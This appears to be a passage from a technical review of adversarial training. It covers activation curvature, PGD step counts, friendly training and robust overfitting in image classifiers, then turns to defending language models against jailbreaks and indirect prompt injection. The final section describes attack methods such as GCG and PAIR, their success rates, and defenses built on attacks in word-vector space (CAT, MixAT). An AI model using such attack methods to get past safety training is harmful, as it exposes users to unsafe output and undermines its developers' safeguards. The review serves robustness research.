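They also cite LiSHT, a smooth function that did worse than ReLU, as evidence against smoothness. That comparison is less convincing because LiSHT is x · tanh(x), which gives the same output for 2 and −2, so it differs from ReLU in much more than curvature.

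Low curvature can't explain all of the ImageNet result, because Xie and colleagues gained 3.9 points while the forward pass still used ReLU. It could account for some of the further gain from replacing ReLU completely, but Singla and colleagues' results make it doubtful that lower curvature is always better. They varied β in the function x / (1 + e^(−βx)), which is SiLU at β = 1 and approaches ReLU as β grows. Its curvature is β/2. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 increased the gap in robust accuracy between training and test images from 1.8 to 38.6 points, but it also raised final robust accuracy on test images from 45.2% to 50.6%.

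### An intermediate curvature

In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) ran a much finer sweep and found the same rise in robustness, followed by a fall. They tested three families of smooth functions, each with a sharpness α from 1 to 50, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Robustness peaked at a curvature between 4 and 10 across two network sizes, three training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The best value of β in Singla and colleagues' sweep has a curvature of 5, which is within this range.

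An 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 54.8% accuracy under attack with a sharpened version of SiLU at a curvature of 7, compared with 51.4% for ReLU and 48.1% for ordinary SiLU. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 85.2% with ReLU to 87.2%. Yu and colleagues trained each setting only once, but the best functions from all three families scored between 54.5% and 54.8%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the three-point lead over ReLU.

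Maximum curvature still can't fully explain the scores. ELU and GELU have similar curvatures, 1.0 and 0.8, but in the same comparison ELU scored 43.1% and GELU 51.7%. Yu and colleagues' evidence for the mechanism is also indirect. They propose that moderate curvature flattens the loss with respect to the weights, and they did find the flattest loss at curvatures between 4 and 10, but they measured it on networks trained in the ordinary way, not adversarially.

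Their other explanation, that low curvature limits what a network can express, needs a qualification. For each of their families, the function with sharpness α satisfies

σ_α(x) = σ₁(αx) / α

A layer can therefore reproduce a sharper function by multiplying the weights before the activation by α and dividing those after it by α. Doing this with SiLU and α = 14 gives exactly the function that scored 54.8%. The network can represent the same functions whatever the choice of α, but α affects which of them training reaches from the usual starting weights, especially if weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, keeps the weights small.

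This may explain an odd finding in Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, that smooth activations worked well only if weight decay did not apply to the learned scales and shifts in batch normalization. Those scales set how large a unit's input is, and therefore how sharply a smooth unit bends. ReLU is not sensitive to scale in this way, because doubling its input doubles its output.

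### Why the comparisons disagree

The gain from a smooth activation function varies widely between studies. This table compares networks trained with different activation functions by their robust accuracy, in percent, under AutoAttack or a similarly strong set of attacks.

| Comparison | ReLU | SiLU | GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, one-step training (Bai) | 26.4 | – | 35.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet (Gowal) | 50.8 | 51.4 | 50.7 |
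| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, extra images (Gowal) | 58.4 | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (*Parameterizing*) | 48.5 | 49.0 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, extra images (*Parameterizing*) | 56.2 | 53.7 | – |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (Yu) | 51.4 | 48.1 | 51.7 |

The ImageNet row comes from Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, and the ResNet-18 rows labeled *Parameterizing* come from *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021). The gain on ImageNet is about nine points. On CIFAR-10, the effect ranges from a gain of one point to a loss of three, and Gowal and colleagues concluded that ReLU "remains a good choice". Even Xie and colleagues found that SiLU and ELU lowered robustness on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

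One possible reason is that the ImageNet networks trained against one attack step, while Gowal and colleagues used ten. If smooth gradients mostly compensate for a weak attack, they should help less when the attack is already strong. The separation experiment suggests that this is not the full explanation, because the attack accounted for the smaller share of the gain and a second step added little. The studies also differ in image size, network and length of training. A direct test would train the same ImageNet network with ReLU and with SiLU, each against one attack step and against ten.

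How activation functions rank also depends on the training settings. Huang and colleagues compared ReLU with three smooth functions on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, after tuning weight decay for each. With 100 epochs of TRADES training, the smooth functions mostly did no better than ReLU. When they repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with 400 epochs, larger batches and weight averaging, SiLU did better than ReLU.

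Some networks learn the shape of their activation function during training. In *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, smooth functions learned this way beat ReLU by 0.9 points on CIFAR-10. With extra images, they beat it by 1.9 points, while ordinary SiLU did 2.5 points worse than ReLU. This fits the idea that a smooth function needs the right sharpness for its task.

*Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025) compared eleven activation functions on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and chose ReLU as the best. It measured robustness only with FGSM, so its ranking deserves little weight.

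### Whether the gain is masking

Smoother gradients should make a network easier to attack, which is the opposite of what gradient masking does. But Xie and colleagues' main evidence is a set of sanity checks and accuracy under PGD, and masked networks can do well on both.

Bai and colleagues' results are more informative because they include AutoAttack. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one attack step at ε = 4/255, once with ReLU and once with GELU, then tested both networks against increasingly strong attacks. Accuracies are in percent.

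| Activation | Clean images | PGD-5 | PGD-10 | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 66.8 | 38.7 | 34.2 | 32.3 | 26.4 |
| GELU | 67.4 | 44.0 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 35.5 |

GELU's advantage over ReLU grew with stronger attacks, from 5.3 points under PGD-5 to 8.0 under PGD-100 and 9.1 under AutoAttack. If the advantage came from gradient masking, it would have shrunk. The weaker attacks overestimated the ReLU network's robustness more than the GELU network's, as one would expect if ReLU's kinks make attacks less effective in testing as well as in training.

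Earlier papers had reported that transformers, which normally use GELU, were more robust than convolutional networks, which normally use ReLU. In the same experiment, a ResNet-50 with GELU and a transformer of similar size both scored 35.5% under AutoAttack, so changing the activation function was enough to close the gap.

### Activation functions in current robust models

The most robust image classifiers now mostly use smooth activations. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) selected four high-performing robust ImageNet classifiers, all trained with three PGD steps at ε = 4/255. Under AutoAttack, Swin-L scored 62.3%, ConvNeXt-L 60.1% and ViT-B 49.7%. These three belong to families whose standard versions use GELU. ResNet-101, whose standard version uses ReLU, scored 42.2%.

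The three GELU designs lost between 1.6 and 2.5 points when the attack changed from 100-step PGD to AutoAttack, and ResNet-101 lost 4.3. These gaps don't suggest that the GELU networks' higher scores come from masking. But the comparison doesn't isolate the activation function, because ResNet-101 is smaller than the others and was trained on a shorter schedule with weaker data augmentation.

On CIFAR-10, SiLU has been common in robust WideResNets since Gowal and colleagues used it in their best models. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) still follows their setup, including SiLU, and reports 55.8% accuracy under AutoAttack for a 28-layer network trained with a new loss. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's list is a 94-layer WideResNet, so it probably uses SiLU too.

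The results for these leading models don't isolate the effect of the activation function on robustness, and other design choices can matter as much. Huang and colleagues rearranged the layers inside each block of a WideResNet and gained about three points while keeping ReLU. *Robust Principles* (2023) reports 44.1% under AutoAttack on ImageNet for a redesigned ResNet-50, compared with 35.5% for Bai and colleagues' version with GELU, though the two networks were also trained differently.

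## Whether stronger training attacks give more robustness at test time

The usual argument for strong training attacks implies that the more thoroughly the attack searches during training, the more robust the finished model should be. Many published comparisons don't test this fairly. A fair comparison keeps the budget fixed and measures robustness on new images, with a much stronger attack than the one used in training.

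### More steps within the same budget

Gowal and colleagues trained 28-layer WideResNets on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with one to sixteen attack steps. They tested the networks with the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack and with MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted aims at the wrong classes in turn, and it took 200 steps from each of ten random starts. They then repeated the experiments with 500,000 extra images that an ordinary classifier had labeled. The table gives accuracies in percent.

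| Steps | Step size | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra images | Robust, extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 76.64 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5/255 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 92.34 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 91.80 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 1.8/255 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 90.99 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 1.8/255 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 1.8/255 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 90.73 | 58.87 |

Robust accuracy rises with the number of attack steps in training, but the gains get smaller. For training without extra images, Gowal and colleagues report gains of 2.59 points from four steps to eight, 0.75 from eight to ten and 0.51 from ten to sixteen. Their table implies a gain of 2.14 points from four to eight, so either the table or the 2.59 in their text is probably in error.

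The gain from ten steps to sixteen is close to the noise. Ten repeats of the ten-step run had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the result for each other setting comes from the better of two trained networks. But the gain was almost the same with extra images, at 0.46 points, so a small real effect is likely.

The attack's reach also changes with the number of steps. With up to four steps, the attack can move a color value by at most 10/255, but the box is 16/255 wide. Eight steps can cover 14/255, ten 18/255 and sixteen 29/255. If a short attack starts near the face opposite the corner it needs to reach, it can't get there even with perfect gradients. The gains from adding steps become small at about the point where the attack can cross the whole box.

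Wang and colleagues saw the same leveling off in an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network. With the step size fixed at ε/6, so that twelve steps can cross the box, going from ten steps to forty made little or no difference to final robustness. When they instead fixed the number of steps at twenty and varied the step size, steps of ε/2 or ε/4 gave the most robust networks and ε/8 gave the least robust.

The one-step result looks like a failed run. Its low clean accuracy suggests that the checkpoint comes from early in training, before catastrophic overfitting. Newer one-step methods come close to multi-step training.

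Going from ten attack steps to sixteen raises the number of passes per batch by 55%, from 11 to 17, and improves robustness by half a point. Gowal and colleagues gained more from other changes, such as averaging the weights, which added 1.4 points with almost no extra computation. They combined weight averaging with TRADES, a larger network and a smooth activation function, and reached 57.2% under AutoAttack without extra images and 65.9% with them, still using ten attack steps.

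Training attacks have therefore changed little. *Robust Alignment* (2026) still uses ten steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues also used ten steps, and the robust ImageNet classifiers that Reznik and colleagues selected in 2026 were trained with three. Longer attacks can explain only a little of the rise in the best AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, from the 44.0% that Croce and colleagues list for Mądry and colleagues' network, which was trained with seven steps, to more than 75%.

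*TAET* (2025) reports a much larger effect of extra steps on long-tailed data, where some classes have far more images than others. Going from five steps to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 74.3%. Each epoch took 85 seconds instead of 54, and thirty steps took 208 seconds. The size of this effect needs confirmation, because the same table lists the ten-step network's accuracy as 60.2% under C&W and only 40.6% under FGSM. C&W, which maximizes the margin by which a wrong class outscores the correct one, is normally a much stronger attack than FGSM, so one of these figures is probably wrong.

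Replacing cross-entropy with the margin can speed up the training attack's search, but it can also make the model less robust. When Gowal and colleagues made this change in the ten-step training attack, accuracy rose from 53.9% to 54.7% under a 40-step attack on the margin, but fell from 50.8% to 48.8% under the full set of attacks. They interpret this as gradient masking. The experiment doesn't directly test Robey and colleagues' version, which runs a separate search for each wrong class.

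### Milder attacks in training

Wang and colleagues also asked when in training a strong attack is needed. They noticed that PGD found well-converged adversarial examples, as measured by FOSC, more easily in the first epochs than later, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs. The resulting network was more robust than one trained with PGD throughout. PGD also converged better against it at the end of training, with FOSC between 0 and 0.1 for more than 35% of the attacked images, compared with less than 30% for the network trained only with PGD.

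They then designed a schedule that strengthens the attack gradually. In epoch t, PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is no higher than

c = max(0.5 − 0.005t, 0)

The threshold reaches zero at epoch 100, so the last 20 epochs use the attack at full strength. An earlier curriculum simply increased the number of PGD steps during training.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training, which uses the mildest change that clearly fools the network:

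minimize L(θ, x + δ, y) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, subject to L(θ, x + δ, y) − min over classes k of L(θ, x + δ, k) ≥ ρ

The constraint requires the network to rank a wrong class above the correct one by a margin of at least ρ. In practice, the program runs PGD until the network misclassifies the image, then takes τ more steps and stops. If the network first misclassifies the image after three steps and τ is 1, it is trained on the image from the fourth step. If the network never misclassifies the image, PGD runs for the full ten steps.

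This rule produces a curriculum in which attacks get stronger as the network learns, with no preset schedule. An untrained network misclassifies about nine in ten CIFAR-10 images before any attack, so with τ = 0 it trains mostly on clean images at first. As the network becomes harder to fool, the attack takes more steps. Zhang and colleagues argue that full-strength attacks mix up the classes too early. When they plotted a network's internal representations, attacked images of one class lay among those of another, which makes the classes hard to separate.

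In their tests, robust accuracy leveled off once τ was above 2, while clean accuracy kept falling. This table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNets of the same design, in percent. All the tests use a budget of 8/255.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD (Mądry) | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| More steps over time | 77.4 | 57.2 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
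| FOSC schedule (Wang) | 85.0 | 63.5 | 48.7 | 47.3 |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 (Zhang) | 89.3 | 65.5 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 (Zhang) | 87.0 | 65.9 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

The advantage shrinks as the test attack gets stronger. Friendly training at 8/255 was 9.4 points ahead of standard training under FGSM, 0.3 ahead under PGD-20 and level under C&W. It kept a two-point advantage in clean accuracy, which is still useful. The FOSC schedule's lead fell from 7.4 points to 2.9 and then to 0.5.

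Wang and colleagues also report that their small network's accuracy under transfer attacks rose from 65.6% to 72.0%. This mainly reflects better clean accuracy, which rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, because the transferred attacks lowered accuracy by less than one point both before and after the gain.

Both papers appeared before AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues later used it to test a friendly version of TRADES, which scored 53.5%, against 53.1% for ordinary TRADES with the same architecture. The friendly version still did better, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. Its clean accuracy also suggests that it was the version trained at 16/255, so its training attack was milder because it stopped early, but stronger because it allowed larger perturbations.

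A similar method by Sitawarin, Chakraborty and Wagner scored 50.7% on the same leaderboard, nearly seven points above Mądry and colleagues' network. This is not strong evidence for milder attacks, because a newer baseline closes the gap. Gowal and colleagues trained the same 34-layer architecture with plain ten-step PGD, kept the most robust checkpoint, and reached 51.2% under a comparably strong set of attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy.

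Milder attacks early in training therefore barely improve robustness under strong tests, but they also seem to do little harm, and friendly training needs fewer gradient computations. This is enough to reject the claim that every update should use the strongest attack available.

### Larger budgets in training

A developer can also train at a larger ε than the one used for testing. If the loss is low throughout the larger box, it is also low in the smaller box inside it. Gowal and colleagues raised the training ε by 10% and 20% but tested at 8/255. The table gives robust accuracies in percent.

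| Training method | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 8.8/255 | Trained at 9.6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 50.80 | 51.65 | 51.81 |
| Plain PGD, extra images | 58.41 | 58.72 | 58.77 |
| TRADES | 51.91 | 52.80 | 52.50 |
| TRADES, extra images | 59.45 | 59.21 | 58.64 |

Without extra images, a 20% larger perturbation budget in plain adversarial training raised robust accuracy by one point and lowered clean accuracy by a little over one point. The robustness gain is about twice that from six more attack steps, and it takes no additional computation. With extra images, plain adversarial training gained much less robustness, and TRADES became less robust and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues suggest that TRADES already balances clean and robust accuracy, which leaves less for a larger budget to improve.

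Much larger budgets can make training fail. Zhang and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-10 at budgets from 0.03 to 0.15, or about 8/255 to 38/255, and tested them at 8/255. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose slightly before dropping sharply once the training budget passed about 0.06, or 15/255. On SVHN, the drop came at about half that budget. Friendly adversarial training tolerated larger budgets, although with τ = 3 it also deteriorated above 0.09. Against the C&W attack, both methods did poorly once the training budget passed about 0.075, so friendly training's tolerance of larger budgets is partly specific to PGD tests.

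Training may fail because ignoring the picture can give a lower loss than responding to it. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 10% for every picture has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, whatever the attacker does. If a strong attack keeps the average loss above 2.3, the easiest way to lower it is to respond less to the picture, and training can settle on giving every picture the same answer. A milder attack early on keeps the loss below 2.3 until the network has learned something useful. This would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that the benefit of starting with weak attacks shrank as they lowered the budget to 2/255.

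The budget at which training fails varies, however. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ten-step PGD training still worked at 16/255. The learning rate, step size and length of training probably all affect the limit.

For friendly training, doubling the training budget to 16/255 raised accuracy at 8/255 by 3.7 points under PGD-20 and 1.8 under C&W, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points. With the friendly version of TRADES, the C&W gain was only 0.1 points. A larger training budget makes more sense if an attacker at test time may also exceed 8/255, because Zhang and colleagues found that it helped more when they tested at 16/255.

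### Robust overfitting

Even training against an attack that always finds the maximum loss only lowers the loss around the training images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD for 200 epochs and reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, after epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then fell to 48.6% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

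They found the same pattern on other data sets. These are accuracies under PGD, in percent, with the final figure averaged over the last five epochs:

| Data set | Budget | Best epoch | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The loss of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10 is about 16 times the gain that Gowal and colleagues got by increasing the number of attack steps from 10 to 16. Differences in when training stopped can therefore easily distort a comparison of training attacks.

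Rice and colleagues argued that early stopping explained the advantage of TRADES over plain PGD training. When they kept the best checkpoint from plain PGD training, its error rate under attack was 43.2%, close to the 43.4% reported for TRADES, which had also relied on an early checkpoint. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rate rose to 50.6%. They chose the checkpoints on the test set, which makes the results slightly optimistic. Gowal and colleagues used separate validation images and stronger attacks, and found TRADES 1.1 points ahead of PGD training. Early stopping explains most of TRADES's original advantage, but probably not all of it.

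Unlike after catastrophic overfitting, PGD fails on most training images here but succeeds on many new ones. Adding a term to the earlier identity makes the difference clear:

worst-case loss on new images = loss found in training + shortfall + generalization gap

The generalization gap is the worst-case loss on new images minus the worst-case loss on training images. A stronger training attack directly reduces only the shortfall between the loss the attack finds and the worst-case loss. In Singla and colleagues' ReLU network, the 33-point gap between training and test images was far larger than the few points by which AutoAttack normally lowers a PGD result, so a stronger attack would not have closed it.

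High robustness on training images can be completely real. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, proved that large enough networks can have an adversarial training error arbitrarily close to zero. Some of these networks also do well on new data if the classes are well separated and the data and perturbation budget meet certain conditions, though some gap between training and new data is unavoidable. The proof shows that such networks exist, but it doesn't show that gradient descent finds them. Attacking the training images with AutoAttack would show how much of a particular network's robustness on them is real.

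### Why robustness on new images falls

In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023), Wang, Li and colleagues trace robust overfitting to reductions in the learning rate. In their runs, overfitting began whenever they reduced the rate and never appeared when they kept it constant. Larger reductions made the overfitting worse.

Their explanation is that small updates let the network memorize individual attacked images. Suppose PGD makes the network answer "dog" for a training picture of a cat by adding faint patterns that the network associates with dogs. At a high learning rate, the network can't memorize many such cases, but at a lower rate it learns to answer "cat" here and so links some dog patterns to cats. An attacker can then make the network mistake a new picture of a dog for a cat by adding those dog patterns.

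To test the memorization part, they collected attacked images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 and showed them to later versions. The later network classified fewer than 25% of them correctly if the learning rate had stayed constant, but most of them correctly if it had been reduced. The errors also followed the predicted pattern. If the network had often mistaken attacked cats for dogs in training before the reduction, it mistook dogs for cats more often on test images afterwards.

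The best robustness comes just after the learning rate drops, so keeping the rate constant isn't a good solution. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules, but all still led to overfitting and none reached the same peak robustness.

Another way to reduce robust overfitting is to strengthen the attack when the learning rate falls. Wang, Li and colleagues found that this worked, as did lowering the rate by less or adding a term to the training objective. With their combined method, they trained for 500 epochs with almost no overfitting. This result and the 2019 experiment on early FGSM training suggest that strong attacks are most useful late in training.

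A stronger attack doesn't always reduce overfitting, though. Wei and colleagues found that overfitting got worse as they raised the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255. They again attribute this to the loss of features that classes share. In their account, these features also raise the scores of wrong classes, so once the training loss is low, they mainly increase it and the network stops relying on them. Larger budgets strengthen this effect. When they also trained the network on another network's class probabilities, which indicate which classes resemble each other, it kept more of the shared features and overfitted less.

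Wang, Li and colleagues tested a wider range, from no attack to 25 steps at 20/255. Overfitting increased up to a budget of about 10/255 and then decreased. They changed the steps and the budget together, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects. Less overfitting at 20/255 doesn't mean better robustness, since a network that can't fit its attacked training images has little robustness to lose later in training.

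### When extra strength pays

A longer training attack helps most when the current one falls well short of the maximum loss. If a much longer search and a gradient-free attack find little extra loss on a saved checkpoint, more steps in training will probably add little robustness. In Gowal and colleagues' series, going from four steps to ten added about three points with or without extra images, which easily justifies the extra computation, but going beyond ten hardly does.

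The network also needs enough capacity to fit the adversarial examples. Wang and colleagues' eight-layer network gained six points of clean accuracy when they introduced strong attacks gradually, so using full-strength PGD from the start had apparently lowered its accuracy. Larger networks do better under the same attack. Gowal and colleagues gained 2.4 points by going from a 28-layer WideResNet to one with 46 layers and twice the width. Shi and colleagues add that the capacity needed to avoid robust overfitting depends on how smooth the function to be learned is. None of these studies varied network size and the number of attack steps together, so the evidence that larger networks benefit more from stronger attacks is indirect.

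Extra training data improves robustness more than extra attack steps do. With 500,000 extra images, two attack steps gave 53.9% robust accuracy, compared with 51.3% for sixteen steps without them. Going from four steps to sixteen added 3.4 points with or without the extra images. The extra images probably help mainly by narrowing the generalization gap. Their quality also matters. When Gowal and colleagues selected their own extra images, 500,000 gave 59.1% but a million gave 58.9%, probably because the added images fitted the ten classes less well.

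Attack steps, network size and the amount of data all draw on the same computation budget. By Bartoldson and colleagues' count, cutting the attack in TRADES from ten steps to five would free more than a third of that budget for a larger network or more images. They fitted scaling laws for network size and the amount and quality of synthetic data to 238 training runs. They then matched the previous record with 20% less computation, mainly because the earlier network had been too large for its training run. Adding the number of attack steps to those laws would show whether ten is still the right number.

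## Training language models against attacks on text

PGD works on images because a color value can change by a tiny amount. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can only add, remove or replace whole tokens. The min-max problem of adversarial training stays the same, but its inner maximization becomes much harder.

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an unsafe answer that the model should refuse to give. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who plants instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that injections can aim at any behavior the user didn't want, even a harmless one such as answering in a different language. A model can often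 recognize a jailbreak by its subject, but to resist an injection it has to track where each instruction came from.

Text has no natural ε, because a rewritten prompt may share hardly any words with the original and still ask for the same thing. Researchers therefore usually limit the number of attempts instead of the size of the change. They report the attack success rate, often counting a case as a success if any attempt works. Attacks on a model that refuses every request have a success rate of zero, so researchers testing a defended model also have to check that it still answers harmless requests.

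### Why the search is harder

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient with respect to those numbers is easy to compute, but it predicts the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token can change the embedding a lot. For example, if δ in model B from earlier can only be −1, 0 or 1, the slope at 0 is 0.2, so an attacker who follows the gradient chooses 1, where the loss is 0.2. The loss at −1 is 3.0, but the attacker can only discover this by running the model there.

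An attacker choosing 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000 has more than 10⁸⁹ possible combinations. Gradient-guided attacks on text therefore use the gradient only to suggest replacements, then run the model on many of them and keep the best. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 forward and backward passes per attack in R2D2, an earlier method that trains models on text from such attacks. A ten-step attack on the word vectors takes 20 passes.

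Gradients are also less useful for attacks on text than on images. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks by the computation they used on 200 harmful requests. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, GCG, a gradient-guided attack, succeeded on 73% of the requests within ten steps and needed about 400 trillion operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure, succeeded on 97% and needed about 39 trillion operations per request to reach 50%.

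The gap was wider on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, at 36% for GCG and 98% for PAIR. Anyone who tested it only with GCG, the white-box attack, would have badly overestimated its robustness. GCG ran for only ten steps, though, and researchers often use 500, so a longer run would probably narrow the gap.

### Gradient steps on word vectors

Continuous adversarial training, or CAT, avoids searching over text. Xhonneux and colleagues add a small change to the vector of every token in a harmful request:

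E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖₂ ≤ ε for every i

Here vᵢ is a token and E(vᵢ) its word vector. Ten gradient steps look for the changes that make a particular harmful answer ŷ most probable. The model then trains to lower

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(a | q)

where y is a refusal, q an ordinary request and a its normal answer. The first two terms make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The last keeps the model from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO leaves out the ordinary requests and instead uses a loss that discourages the model from drifting far from its original behavior.

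Xhonneux and colleagues report that this takes at least 299 times less computation than R2D2, measured in passes through the model. The difference in practice seems smaller. *MixAT* (2025), which builds on CAT, lists 128 hours of GPU time for R2D2 and about 13 for CAT on the same model, Zephyr 7B.

The altered vectors generally don't correspond to any text. Xhonneux and colleagues set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of a word vector. Two word vectors of average length at right angles are 1.41 times that length apart, which is 14 to 28 times ε. The allowed region around a word therefore probably contains few other words, if any. A low loss throughout the region doesn't guarantee a low loss when an attacker replaces the word.

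Robustness carried over at least partly to text attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, then tested them on 40 harmful requests with three text attacks not used in training. Phi-3-Mini trained with CAPO resisted all three attacks on every request. After training with CAT, Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B were still vulnerable to one of the attacks, PAIR, which had a high success rate on both. Fine-tuning a Gemma model with CAPO's loss but without the altered vectors did not make it more robust.

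One attack step of length ε gave about as much robustness as ten steps, though the model lost slightly more of its usefulness. This result would make sense if the loss is nearly linear in such small regions.

They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under the continuous attack and its loss under GCG, and suggest that the continuous attack, which takes less compute, can stand in for GCG. But their p-value of 0.0075 is what a standard test gives for this correlation with only four data points, and four related models are weak evidence for replacing text attacks in evaluations.

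### Combining word vectors with real text

*MixAT* begins with text that an attacker could actually send. It has a language model paraphrase harmful requests in persuasive ways, and then searches the region around the paraphrase's word vectors:

allowed inputs = { x′ + δ : x′ is a paraphrase of x, ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε }

By default, half of the training batches start from paraphrases and half from the plain requests. The table shows results for Zephyr, in percent. The last column is the share of requests that got a harmful answer when asked directly or through any of six attacks.

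| Training attack | Harmless requests answered | Paraphrase attack | PAIR | GCG | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gradient-guided text (R2D2) | 33.6 | 65.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 77.5 |
| Word vectors (CAT) | 50.8 | 40.0 | 42.5 | 5.0 | 70.0 |
| Paraphrases | 94.0 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 77.5 |
| Paraphrases and word vectors, in separate batches | 47.2 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 22.5 |
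| Word vectors around paraphrases (*MixAT*) | 74.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 | 15.0 |

Training on a single kind of attack left at least 70% of the requests open to some other kind. CAT did well against GCG but poorly against paraphrases, and training on paraphrases had the opposite result. Training on both removed most of the remaining vulnerability, including to PAIR and GCG, which *MixAT* did not use in training. The advantage of searching around the paraphrases over using the two attacks separately is less certain, because the tests used 40 requests and the difference between 22.5% and 15.0% is three requests.

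Some of the robustness may come from refusing too much. The table's 250 harmless requests are designed to detect this. On Llama-3-8B, *MixAT* cut the rate at which any attack succeeded from 90% to 25%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 98% to 40%.

Papers also report conflicting results for PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, both on Zephyr. *MixAT* reports the reverse ranking for the released versions of the same models, with 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against CAT. PAIR's strength depends on which model does the rewriting and on the number of attempts, so readers can't judge it from the attack's name alone.

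The training attacks also need to be updated as the model changes. When *MixAT* generated all of them in advance against the original model, the rate at which at least one attack succeeded rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama-3-8B. Adding some GCG attacks to the training mix lowered the rate to 7.5% on Zephyr, but training took almost eight times as long.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) also improves on CAT, keeping the same attacks but giving more weight to examples with higher loss. Each example's weight is proportional to e^(loss/T), with T adjusted during training. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the harder one gets 88% of the weight at T = 1 and 55% at T = 10. On Mistral-7B, the weighting lowered CAPO's average attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%.

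That average covers direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and one other automated attack. It leaves out PAIR and paraphrases, which were the most effective against CAT in *MixAT*'s tests. In one run on Llama-3-8B, the reweighted version of CAT reduced the average to zero, but the model answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless questions.

### A theory of why robustness carries over

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gave the first theoretical explanation of how training on altered word vectors can protect against altered inputs. Fu and Wang study a linear transformer, a simplified version of the networks behind language models. Its prompt contains solved examples of a regression problem, and the model has to predict the answer to a new one. A matrix W turns each example x into an embedding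 Wx. The attack changes the embeddings by up to ε in training, but changes the last few examples in testing. They prove an upper bound on the test error, and this bound falls as ε grows.

The result is geometrically plausible. If an attacker changes x by δ, the embedding changes by Wδ, whose length is at most σ‖δ‖, where σ is the largest singular value of W (the most that W stretches any vector). A region of radius ε around the embedding therefore covers every input change no longer than ε/σ. Suppose W doubles lengths in one direction and halves them in another. With ε = 0.1, training covers input changes of up to 0.05 in the doubled direction and up to 0.2 in the halved one.

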